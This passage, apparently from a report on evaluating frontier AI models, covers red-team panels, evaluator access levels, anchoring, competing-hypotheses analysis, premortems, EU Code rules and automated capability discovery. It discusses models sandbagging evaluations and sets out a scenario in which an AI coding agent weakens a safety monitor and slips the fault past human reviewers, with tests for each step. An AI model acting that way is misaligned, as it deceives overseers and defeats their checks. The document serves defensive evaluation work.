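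The panel overestimated several Soviet capabilities. For example, it said the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. It also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a system to detect submarines without using sound. Instead of lowering its estimate, it suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one without American intelligence noticing.

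An undetected system was possible, but the panel treated the unsuccessful search as if it had almost no chance of detecting one. In the earlier formula, this amounts to setting the sensitivity close to zero, which leaves the prior almost unchanged. Someone who reasons this way needs independent grounds for thinking the search was weak, because otherwise no result could lower the estimate.

The choice of members contributed to the problem. In 1978, the Senate intelligence committee criticised the panel for representing only one segment of opinion. The panel's members broadly agreed that the CIA was too optimistic, so they had little reason to challenge each other.

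Defenders of Team B say its job was to argue the opposing case, not to write a balanced report. The CIA had underestimated the growth of Soviet missile forces in the 1960s. Pipes also argued that the agency's analysts were mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. Team B forced the analysts to defend that assumption. The CIA's own estimates were not reliably better. An internal review in 1989 found that the agency had overestimated the Soviet threat every year from 1974 to 1986.

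The defence justifies the exercise better than it justifies the panel's conclusions. A one-sided team can expose a weak assumption, but its figures shouldn't replace the original estimate unless someone neutral has compared the evidence. An AI red team that suspects a hidden capability could also state in advance which result would make it less suspicious.

### Opponents for safety cases

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, citing evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers appoint challengers, some from outside the company, to find flaws in the argument. They expect the challengers to counter biases in the teams that built the system and wrote the case.

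Their example is an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm in cyberattacks. It rests on two claims, that the model would not make attackers better at conventional attacks in any realistic setting and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Evaluators can test the first claim against known attacks. The second covers attacks that nobody has thought of, so an opponent could reasonably ask how any list of tests could support it.

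The opponent can weaken the safety case without demonstrating a dangerous ability. Barrett and colleagues looked at a seven-part fragment of the argument in which every part had to be right. If the parts are independent, each needs 99.3% confidence to give 95% confidence in the whole fragment (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If the opponent shows that one part deserves only 80%, confidence in the fragment falls to about 77%. Real safety cases have many more parts, although some may include separate lines of evidence that still hold if one fails.

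Someone whose only aim is to find flaws will find some in any long argument. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that developers rank objections by how much each would affect the conclusion, how likely it is to be valid and how much work it would take to resolve. Nemeth's research suggests choosing challengers who really doubt the safety claim. Team B shows the danger of choosing only people who share the same doubt. Developers could reduce that danger by also asking someone to look for reasons an alarming result might be false.

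### What outside evaluators are able to see

Outside challengers can find only what their access and time allow. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information from the developer | When it may be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
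| AL1 | Ask questions and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates or models with low risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also examine all its internal workings and train it further | Comprehensive | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

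In the UK auditing game, the blue team recognised that the model Cedar was sandbagging only after being allowed to train it. Evaluators with AL1 access couldn't have run that test. AL1 can still include a version of the model without refusals or safety filters, which lets evaluators measure abilities that are hidden in the public version. If evaluators get no access before release, safeguards may hide what the model can do, and evaluators will find any danger only after people can use it.

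Information from the developer can reveal gaps in its own tests. If outside evaluators learn that the developer never tried a certain tool, for example, they can start there. Charnock and colleagues argue that better access and more time can reduce false alarms as well as misses, because evaluators can repeat a test that gave a surprising result and find out whether a fault in the set-up caused it.

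Evaluators often have little time. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some other evaluations have lasted more than 20 working days. In a few days, outsiders may only be able to run existing tests, but several weeks gives them time to design new ones for the particular model, correct mistakes and follow up anything odd. Even a day or two can matter, as METR's late discovery at OpenAI showed.

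Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or details of a model's safeguards, and one who works for several companies might pass on knowledge without meaning to. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated member of staff to coordinate the work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

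More information can also make outside evaluators less independent. If they read the company's results first, they may anchor on them and search in the same places, which would increase the overlap between the two lists and make the model look more thoroughly tested than it is. Evaluators could avoid this by first working without the company's results and recording what they find, then using the results to decide where to look next.

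## Does comparing alternative hypotheses improve judgement?

Evaluators who record their own findings before reading a company's results avoid one anchor, but they often have to work with figures they have already seen, such as the previous model's score. Telling them to ignore these figures probably won't help much, because warnings did little in the anchoring experiments. Psychologists and intelligence agencies have tried more specific instructions, such as arguing against the number or comparing several explanations of the same evidence.

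### Considering the opposite

Considering the opposite means listing reasons why an initial value or belief might be wrong. If people anchor because facts that fit the anchor come to mind more easily, looking for facts that don't fit should partly offset the effect. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested this in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000) with 60 German car experts (44 mechanics and 16 dealers), all with more than five years' experience.

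A researcher took a ten-year-old Opel to each expert's workplace and posed as a customer who wanted to know whether a dent was worth repairing. He told some experts he thought the car should sell for 2,800 marks and others 5,000 marks, and asked whether that was too high or too low. He then asked for their own estimates, but first told half of them that a friend thought his figure was wrong and asked them for reasons against it.

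| | Average estimate after hearing 2,800 marks | Average estimate after hearing 5,000 marks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Arguments against the figure | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Listing arguments reduced the difference by two-thirds, from about 1.6 standard deviations to about 0.5. But each of the four groups had only 15 people, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. The published test results imply a 95% range of roughly 20 to 1,370 marks, which includes almost no benefit and complete removal of the anchoring effect.

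Politeness could also explain the result, because an expert might hesitate to contradict a customer until the friend's opinion made it easier. Mussweiler and his co-authors therefore ran a second study, in which they told 31 students that the anchors were random. The students considered, for example, whether Chancellor Helmut Kohl's chance of winning the next election was above or below 20% or 80%. Some then listed three arguments that he would win, some three that he would lose, and some none. Arguments for a win raised estimates after both anchors, and arguments for a loss lowered them. The difference between estimates after the high and low anchors did not change significantly.

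Listing reasons therefore seems to push an estimate in the direction of the reasons. This helps if the estimate was wrong in the other direction, but it can make an accurate estimate worse, as Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge. Someone also told the car experts which way to argue. An evaluator who has seen a previous score of 10% may not know whether it will make her estimate too low or too high. She could list reasons in both directions, for example that the new model uses tools better, or that the old model had seen some answers in training. The study didn't test whether people can do this without a prompt.

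### How the analysis of competing hypotheses works

The analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) compares several explanations at once. Heuer, the former CIA officer, developed it for intelligence analysts. It has eight steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Work along each row, rating how consistent the item is with each hypothesis.
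4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between the hypotheses.
5. Add up the inconsistent ratings in each column and tentatively favour the hypothesis that the evidence contradicts least.
6. Check whether a different reading of a few critical items would change the ranking.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Identify what to look for in future.

Analysts using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) often rate each item of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent with a hypothesis) to +2 (highly consistent), but only the negative ratings count towards the hypothesis's score. Suppose four items strongly support hypothesis A and one strongly contradicts it, while hypothesis B has almost no support and one mild contradiction. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so ACH favours B.

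Heuer deliberately ignored supporting evidence because people easily find support for an explanation they already like, and the same evidence may fit other explanations just as well. Contradictions can be informative, and METR relied on one when it questioned OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack.

But David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami, who later tested ACH, argue that it misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas about disproof. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, though no number of white swans can prove it. Intelligence analysts usually ask about a particular case, such as whether a country is building a nuclear weapon, and a single piece of evidence rarely settles such a question. It also rarely settles whether a particular model has a dangerous ability.

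ACH also doesn't define "consistent". Karvetski and Mandel (2020) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that one analyst might take it to mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and another the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

### Did ACH help analysts?

Heuer's own account of the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it "surprisingly effective" and "proven". The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that in 2000 Robert Folker of the US Air Force compared it with less formal approaches and found it had a significant advantage. Later trials have mostly been less favourable.

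Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to two groups. One group had just completed training in ACH and had to use it, while the other could use any approach. The analysts judged how likely a person was to belong to each of four fictional tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as having a job or using social media, were in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent, the correct probabilities are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

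| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average total of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Correlation between analysts' ratings of how useful each characteristic was and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random numbers would have produced an average error of 33 points, so both groups did poorly. The difference in accuracy between them could be due to chance, because the 95% range for ACH's effect runs from reducing the error by 2 points to increasing it by 11. The trial doesn't establish that ACH made analysts less accurate, but it makes a large benefit unlikely on this kind of task. The evidence on whether the probabilities fit together logically (coherence) was a little stronger. Probabilities that were too high overall accounted for 73% of the ACH group's error and 50% of the other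 group's, a statistically significant difference.

Users of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) were much better at recognising informative characteristics, but those who did this well were no more accurate than those who did it badly. The researchers suggest that ACH makes people examine each item of evidence carefully but gives them a poor rule for combining the items.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the same 50 analysts' written work, so their study adds detail but isn't a separate trial. They found that 80% of the analysts without ACH drew a similar matrix anyway, and most of those with ACH broke its main rule by also counting supporting evidence. Both groups mixed the two approaches, which would make any effect of ACH harder to detect. The ACH group was also less likely to use the tribes' shares of the population, although these made a large difference to the answer.

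In another experiment, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) found that ACH users tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

Real analysts rarely have exact statistics like those in the tribe task. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence about whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check that used words such as "likely" and statements from two informants rated for reliability. Before seeing the cases, participants said what probability each term or rating meant to them, so the researchers could calculate what each person should conclude from their own numbers.

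Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75%, trusts a weak informant 55% of the time and trusts a strong one 95% of the time. The background check says the suspect is likely to be a street artist and the weak informant agrees, but the strong informant says he is a gang member. The odds that he is a street artist are then:

(0.75 / 0.25) × (0.55 / 0.45) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.19

This is a probability of about 16%. An analyst using ACH can reach the same verdict. The researchers' illustration adjusts the ratings for reliability and relevance, and gives the gang-member hypothesis 2.5 points of inconsistency and the street-artist hypothesis 4. But the analyst can't tell from those scores how likely either hypothesis is.

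The group using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did no better than the other group on any of several tests of coherence. People in both groups gave different answers to equivalent cases and changed their minds too little in response to the evidence. ACH users also treated uninformative evidence as if it favoured one side. The cases had no correct answers, so this trial couldn't measure accuracy directly.

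Dhami and colleagues (2024) questioned whether analysts have the bias that ACH is meant to correct. Of 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets, 66% weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% relied only on supporting evidence and 15% relied only on contradictions, as ACH recommends. When the credibility of the evidence changed, 98% of those who weighed both kinds changed their choice accordingly. Only a third of those who relied on contradictions did so, but there were just nine of them. The researchers had labelled each item as consistent or inconsistent, so the study couldn't detect bias in how analysts look for evidence or interpret it.

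A second experiment, with 161 university staff and students, compared ways of presenting the information. People who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than people who saw ACH's usual layout or plain text. Evaluators who want to use a matrix could therefore try this layout.

Mandel worked on most of these trials. In a 2024 review of six experiments, he and John Wilcox concluded that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm. Other researchers' results are broadly similar. In a trial by Maegherman and colleagues with 191 law students, ACH didn't affect whether the students looked for evidence that might clear a suspect or how likely they thought he was to be guilty. Only about a third of the students in the ACH group reported using the matrix. In an earlier study with only 24 participants, Lehner and colleagues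 found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in non-analysts but not in analysts.

### Correcting and averaging the estimates

Correcting the analysts' numbers afterwards did improve their answers in the 2018 trial. The researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100%. For example, if an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, they took 5 points off each. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each probability by the total instead reduced it to 13.

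Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below the original figure. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three people, so a small evaluation team could get much of it.

Some of this improvement has little to do with expertise. An average of many random guesses will put each tribe close to 25%, which is nearer the correct answers than a typical random guess. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes from most to least likely, which averaging random numbers did not do. The analysts' judgements therefore contained some information that individual errors had obscured.

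Averaging estimates can't remove an error that all the evaluators share, such as anchoring on the same earlier score, so they should make their estimates separately before discussing them.

### The defence of ACH

Defenders of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) value it for more than accuracy. Heuer recommended it for controversial questions because it leaves a record of what the analyst considered. Gustafson's *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* links criticism of ACH's accuracy to early overenthusiasm for such techniques. He argues that setting indicators in advance helps analysts notice weak signals before a threat becomes obvious, and protects them from hindsight bias.

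The trials also tested only part of ACH. Thinking of a hypothesis that nobody has considered may be the most valuable step, but the trials couldn't measure whether ACH helps with this, because participants in both the tribe and graffiti tasks received a complete list of hypotheses.

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a pilot study for the research institute RAND, reviewed a limited sample of publications from the CIA and other agencies. The minority that used structured techniques, which include ACH, covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications. But analysts weren't randomly assigned to use the techniques, so the more thorough ones may have been more likely to use them. A broader analysis can also be less accurate. Some publications didn't make their key assumptions or reasoning clear,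 so using a structured technique doesn't guarantee a useful record. Artner and colleagues drew no firm conclusions and suggested controlled experiments.

In response to the complaint that laboratory tasks are too simple, the critics Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami say they see no reason why a method that didn't help with exact figures should help with less clear evidence. The graffiti trial gives their view some support, although its participants weren't professional analysts.

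### Comparing explanations for a low score

Suppose a model gets a low score on a test of a dangerous ability. After seeing the score, an evaluator thinks there is a 60% chance that the model lacks the ability, a 30% chance that the test didn't elicit it, and a 10% chance that the model is sandbagging. She then raises the token budget in stages, and the score rises steadily.

She estimates how likely this result would be under each explanation. She puts this probability at 10% if the model lacks the ability, since it might still gain a little from luck or partial progress, and at 60% if the original test gave the model too little room to work. If the model is sandbagging, she puts it at 20%, since the model could hold back at every budget. She then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each prior by the matching likelihood and dividing by the total, 0.26.

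| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of a steady rise | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ability | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 23% |
| Under-elicitation | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 69% |
| Sandbagging | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 8% |

The probability that the model has the ability rises from 40% to 77%.

With ACH, she might rate the steady rise as highly inconsistent with a lack of ability (−2), somewhat inconsistent with sandbagging (−1) and consistent with under-elicitation. She would remove the original low score from the matrix because it fits all three explanations. ACH would also rank under-elicitation first, but would put sandbagging above a lack of ability. By Bayes' rule, a lack of ability is still three times as likely as sandbagging, because it started out six times as likely and the new evidence only halved that ratio. ACH has no step for including starting probabilities, so it could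 lead her to take sandbagging too seriously.

Bayes' rule depends on numbers that the evaluator has to guess. If a model without the ability had a 30% rather than a 10% chance of showing a steady rise, a lack of ability and under-elicitation would be equally likely, at 47% each. Following Heuer's sixth step, she can vary the doubtful figures and report how much the answer changes.

Counting the same evidence more than once causes errors with either method. If the score rises on three almost identical tests and she treats them as independent, Bayes' rule gives a 98% probability of under-elicitation. If the second and third tests added nothing new, the correct probability is still 69%.

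She might also have left out the right explanation. For example, a faulty grader could accept more wrong answers when a larger budget gives the model more attempts. She could give this explanation a prior of 10%, taken from the 60% for a lack of ability, and the same 60% likelihood as under-elicitation. Its probability would then rise to 19%, and the probability that the model has the ability would fall from 77% to 65%. A similar omission led to the blue team's false alarm about Yew in the UK auditing game.

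### Choosing the next test

None of these trials involved people testing AI models, and evaluators have an advantage over the analysts who took part. Intelligence analysts often have to wait for new evidence, but an evaluator can usually run another test and choose one for which the explanations predict different results. ACH might help with that choice, since its users were good at recognising informative evidence. The evaluator would learn little from repeating the original test, because all three explanations predict another low score.

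Suppose she instead plans to test the model with a better scaffold. Before running the test, she writes down the chance that the model will pass under each hypothesis: 5% if it lacks the ability, since it might use a shortcut, 70% if the problem was under-elicitation, and 40% if the model is sandbagging.

| Explanation | Before the test | If the model passes | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
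| No ability | 23% | 2% | 46% |
| Under-elicitation | 69% | 92% | 44% |
| Sandbagging | 8% | 6% | 10% |

Writing the predictions down first makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. It also shows whether the test could affect the decision. If the model fails, there is still a 54% chance it has the ability. Under Kaur's rule for releasing a model, that is too high if releasing a dangerous model would do at least as much harm as a needless delay.

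To justify release, the evaluator would need a test that a capable model rarely fails. If a model with the ability would pass 95% of the time, whether or not it had been sandbagging before, a failure would leave about a 15% probability that the model has the ability. Kaur's rule would then allow release if a dangerous release were three times as harmful as a needless delay, but not if it were ten times as harmful.

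## Do scenarios and premortems widen what gets tested?

Evaluators can compare only the explanations they have listed, and can plan tests only for dangers that someone has thought of. Scenario analysis and premortems are two ways to come up with more of both. In scenario analysis, people write a story in which a model contributes to some harm and work out what would have to happen at each stage. In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why.

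### From a story to a set of tests

A scenario is a more concrete version of a threat model, with an actor, an aim and a sequence of steps. For each step, evaluators identify the ability the actor would need, design a test for it, and decide what they would expect to observe if the step were becoming possible.

Suppose the actor is an AI agent that writes code for an AI company's safety team. It wants the company to approve a monitoring system that overlooks certain dangerous actions.

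| Step | Ability the agent needs | Possible test | Sign that the step is becoming possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out which tasks affect the monitor | Inferring a project's purpose from partial information | Show the agent parts of a mock project and ask what each is for | Agents can read the team's planning documents |
| Weaken the monitor | Creating a fault that has one particular effect | Ask the agent to make a copy of the monitor miss one type of action | Agents write most of the monitor's code |
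| Get the change approved | Making the fault look harmless | Mix faulty changes with honest ones and count how many faults reviewers catch | Staff no longer read every change |
| Keep the fault in place | Pursuing an aim over several weeks | Run a long simulated project in which staff notice odd results | Agents keep notes between sessions |

These tests tell the agent what to do, so they measure capability and not propensity.

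Writing out the steps can also reveal gaps in a test. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the faults in the third test. If they investigate the agent after the first fault they catch, it has a 10% chance of getting a fault past them before then. If they treat each fault as an honest mistake and let the agent continue, that chance rises to 88% over 20 independent attempts. Evaluators therefore need to test how staff respond to a fault as well as how often they notice one.

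Evaluators can create more tests by changing one part of the scenario at a time. For example, if the company uses another copy of the model to review code, the agent might not have to fool a person. It would need the other copy to cooperate or to make the same mistake, and a test with human reviewers would not measure either.

### Why people don't notice what is missing

A detailed scenario can make it harder to think of anything outside it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this problem with a fault tree, a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. In Heuer's account of the experiment, the full tree had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems".

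Experienced mechanics estimated how many of 100 breakdowns belonged to each branch of a fault tree. A second group saw the tree with three of the main branches missing, so they should have counted all the cases from those branches under "all other problems". Heuer reports that they raised that category by only half as much as they should have. People who weren't mechanics did much worse.

For example, suppose the three missing branches account for 40 breakdowns in 100 and "all other problems" for 8. Someone who sees the shorter tree should put 48 under "all other problems". If she adds only half of the missing 40, she will put 28 there and wrongly spread the other 20 over the listed branches.

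Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether people underestimate the causes missing from a fault tree because they don't think of them, are unsure which branch they belong to, or trust the tree to be complete. The main reason was that people didn't think of them, and uncertainty about the branches added to the error. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still did not adjust fully for the missing causes.

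Safety cases also contain omissions. *The Next Accident Awaits*, a post on a system safety mailing list, cites a 2006 review by Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease, who found that all three safety cases they studied left out evidence. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, but a reviewer who reads only the finished argument is in much the same position as the mechanics with the shorter tree.

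If a company gives its reviewers a list of five dangers and a box marked "other", they will probably put too little in the box. This is another reason for outside reviewers to record their own ideas first.

### How a premortem works

Collins's *The premortem* describes the usual procedure, which the psychologist Gary Klein set out in 2007. The leader explains the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of, including any they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until all the reasons are listed, and the leader uses the list to improve the plan.

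In a premortem before a capability test, the leader might ask the team to imagine that the evaluators found nothing dangerous, the company released the model, and six months later criminals used it for an attack it had failed to carry out in testing. Team members might suggest that the criminals gave the model a tool the testers had left out, or divided the work among several agents. The team can test both explanations before release.

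The team could also imagine the opposite mistake, in which the company held back a model for three months and then learned that the model never had the ability. Perhaps the grader had accepted a trick that would not work on a real target. This exercise would help the team find ways to check for false alarms.

### Lower confidence and better detection

In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, participants gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. People often treat this as evidence that premortems help find problems, and Klein described it as a 30% increase in people's ability to identify reasons correctly. Collins points out that the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

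Other trials measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and compared five conditions. A premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had failed, lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

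Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who considered a university's plan for getting people to change their passwords after a possible security breach. A premortem lowered confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task did. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem in a group rather than alone made no significant difference to confidence. Neither experiment measured whether the students found real flaws in the plan.

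A premortem can make an evaluator less confident in a test without improving the test. In the earlier example, a prior of 30% and a sensitivity of 0.90 left about a 4% probability of a hidden ability after a clean result. Suppose the test's true sensitivity is only 0.60, and a premortem leads the evaluator to use that figure. She will correctly put the probability at about 15%, but the test will still miss four in ten models with the ability. If she adds a second test that catches half of the models the first one misses, a clean result from both will leave a probability of about 8%.

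Lowering confidence can also be a mistake. If the original test really had a sensitivity of 0.90, the same premortem would make her estimate too high.

The best evidence on detection comes from an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes in detail. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or premortems. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new type of fuse. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew of serious problems that the original planners had missed.

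The premortem teams found more of those problems. They also found more risks that experts rated as both creative and plausible without knowing which method each team had used. Of these trials, this one is most like a search for an unexpected capability, but its 101 people formed only about 17 to 25 teams.

Madeline Peabody's experiments in 2017 had mixed results. In the first, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, using a premortem for half of them and a standard military method for the rest. When they used a premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls, were less prone to fixation, and took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises.

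In the second experiment, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task with either a premortem or a method that asked them to imagine the worst case. The two methods produced different kinds of reasons and solutions, but the numbers did not differ significantly. In a third experiment, with 82 people and a complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. For evaluators who want a wider range of tests, the difference in kind may matter more than the number, so it may be worth trying both methods.

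Finding a problem doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams that listed an average of 17.8 reasons their games might fail. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, yet few teams simplified their designs.

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, also found that imagining failure made people no more likely to act to improve their results. In three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total, participants made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined doing badly became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined doing well, but they also blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck. A team of evaluators might similarly blame an imagined failure on a lack of time or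 access and overlook its own choice of tests. The leader could counter this by asking for at least one cause of failure that the team could fix, and by making someone responsible for each new test.

Organisations that regularly use premortems tend to report good results. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US energy facilities, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex. It concluded that they had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. But this was a review of existing practice, so it can't show how many of the risks the teams would have found without premortems.

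### Does imagining a danger make it seem more likely?

The main objection to scenarios is that people may come to believe them. In 1978 the psychologist John Carroll reported an experiment in which people imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did, although the exercise gave them no new evidence.

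*Judged frequency of lethal events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found related errors in people's estimates of how often various causes of death occur. It traced these errors partly to how easily people could remember or imagine each cause. Telling people to avoid the errors did not help.

Scenarios can also make a danger seem less likely when they are hard to imagine. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a disease. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who struggled to imagine vague symptoms thought they were less likely to. An evaluator who tries and fails to picture how a model could cause an unfamiliar harm might therefore dismiss that harm too readily.

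People who use scenarios can reply that scenarios are meant to suggest tests, and that other evidence is needed to judge how likely they are. A vivid story about sabotage is a reason to check whether an agent can hide a fault from reviewers. If the agent can't do so in a good test, the scenario has been useful and evaluators can lower their estimate of the risk.

Probabilities taken directly from scenarios also depend heavily on how people write the scenarios, which can impose limits that don't come from evidence about the model. If someone divides a story into 100 necessary steps and gives each at most a 99% chance, the whole story can't have more than a 37% chance. Listing 100 independent ways to cause harm instead, each with at least a 1% chance, implies at least a 63% chance that one will happen.

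The reply works less well when evaluators have more scenarios than they can test, because they then need some idea of which are plausible. They can reduce this problem by having people who did not write the scenarios estimate how likely each one is, and by also considering what resources each test would need and whether its result could change a decision. A test of an unlikely but catastrophic scenario may be worth running first if it needs few resources.

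### What the EU Code requires

Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers of the most advanced models who choose to sign agree to identify each model's "systemic risks" and write appropriate scenarios for each risk. The experts who led the drafting, in a statement published in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, describe the Code as a tool for complying with the EU's AI Act.

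The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) notes that four risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers also have to look for other risks, using sources such as incident reports and near misses. This search matters because a fixed list of four could have the same effect as the shorter fault tree.

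The Code lets developers decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as they are "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing the risk. A developer could therefore write a detailed scenario with a test for every step, or a brief one that suggests no tests.

Its rules on testing address omissions more directly by requiring model evaluations to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours, the limits of the model's abilities and emergent properties. This goes beyond what most companies had promised when Stelling and colleagues scored their policies in 2025 and found few commitments to look for unknown risks.

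The Code requires developers to use their scenarios to model how each risk could lead to harm, and then to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. They can express the estimate in words, such as "moderate", or as a range of numbers. They must also consider other evidence, including test results, and allow a safety margin for factors such as under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. These rules give some protection against relying on a persuasive story, but a developer with only a few weak tests may still have little other evidence.

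Before release, developers must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for considering the model safe would no longer hold. In the sabotage example, one such condition might be that staff stop reading every change an agent makes to the code. After release, developers must monitor how people use the model. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that on 17 July 2026 the Commission's AI Office discussed with signatories how information about real-world use could complement pre-release tests. Such information could reveal a route to harm that no scenario included, but only after people have access to the model.

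## Can automated search find abilities nobody thought to test?

People can write only as many scenarios and tests as their time and imagination allow. A language model can write thousands of tasks for a few hundred dollars, including some that no evaluator may have thought of. Automated methods may also help detect dangers that evaluators anticipated but that occur too rarely for an ordinary test to catch.

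### A model that invents tests

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, describe a method in which one model, the "scientist", sets tasks for another, the "subject". They can be two copies of the same model. Automated Capability Discovery (ACD) keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting, and repeats five steps:

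1. ACD shows the scientist a sample of tasks from the archive and asks for something new.
2. The scientist writes a task as a short program, with instructions for the subject and a rule for scoring the answer. It sees how the subject does and can revise the task several times to correct mistakes or change the difficulty.
3. ACD finds the five most similar tasks in the archive, and OpenAI's GPT-4o decides whether the new one is "interestingly new". If it isn't, ACD discards it.
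4. The subject attempts the task five times. A program scores the answers if it can, and otherwise GPT-4o acts as the judge. A success rate of at least 60% counts as success.
5. ACD adds the task and the result to the archive, where they influence later proposals.

Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with each of three pairs of models.

| Scientist | Subject | New tasks kept | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
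| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

The first run cost $450, or about 34 cents per task kept. GPT-4o still classified around 20% of proposals as new at the end of the run, which suggests the search was far from complete.

The scientist model could find weaknesses that it couldn't have learned about in training. In the second run, GPT-4o wrote a logic puzzle that sent Llama 3 8B into an endless loop, even though that version of Llama came out after GPT-4o's training data ended.

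### Can the judge be trusted?

Lu and colleagues asked crowd workers to check tasks from the first run, and the workers considered 92.2% of them clear and valid. The workers also mostly agreed with the automated judge's scores, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that the workers accepted with the share of the workers' passes that the judge also gave.

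When the judge was wrong, it more often passed a bad answer than failed a good one. It was least reliable on very difficult tasks. People's estimates of the success rate fell steeply as tasks got harder, but the judge's estimates barely changed. An evaluator looking for unexpected abilities will be most interested in successes on hard tasks, where the judge is most likely to pass a bad answer.

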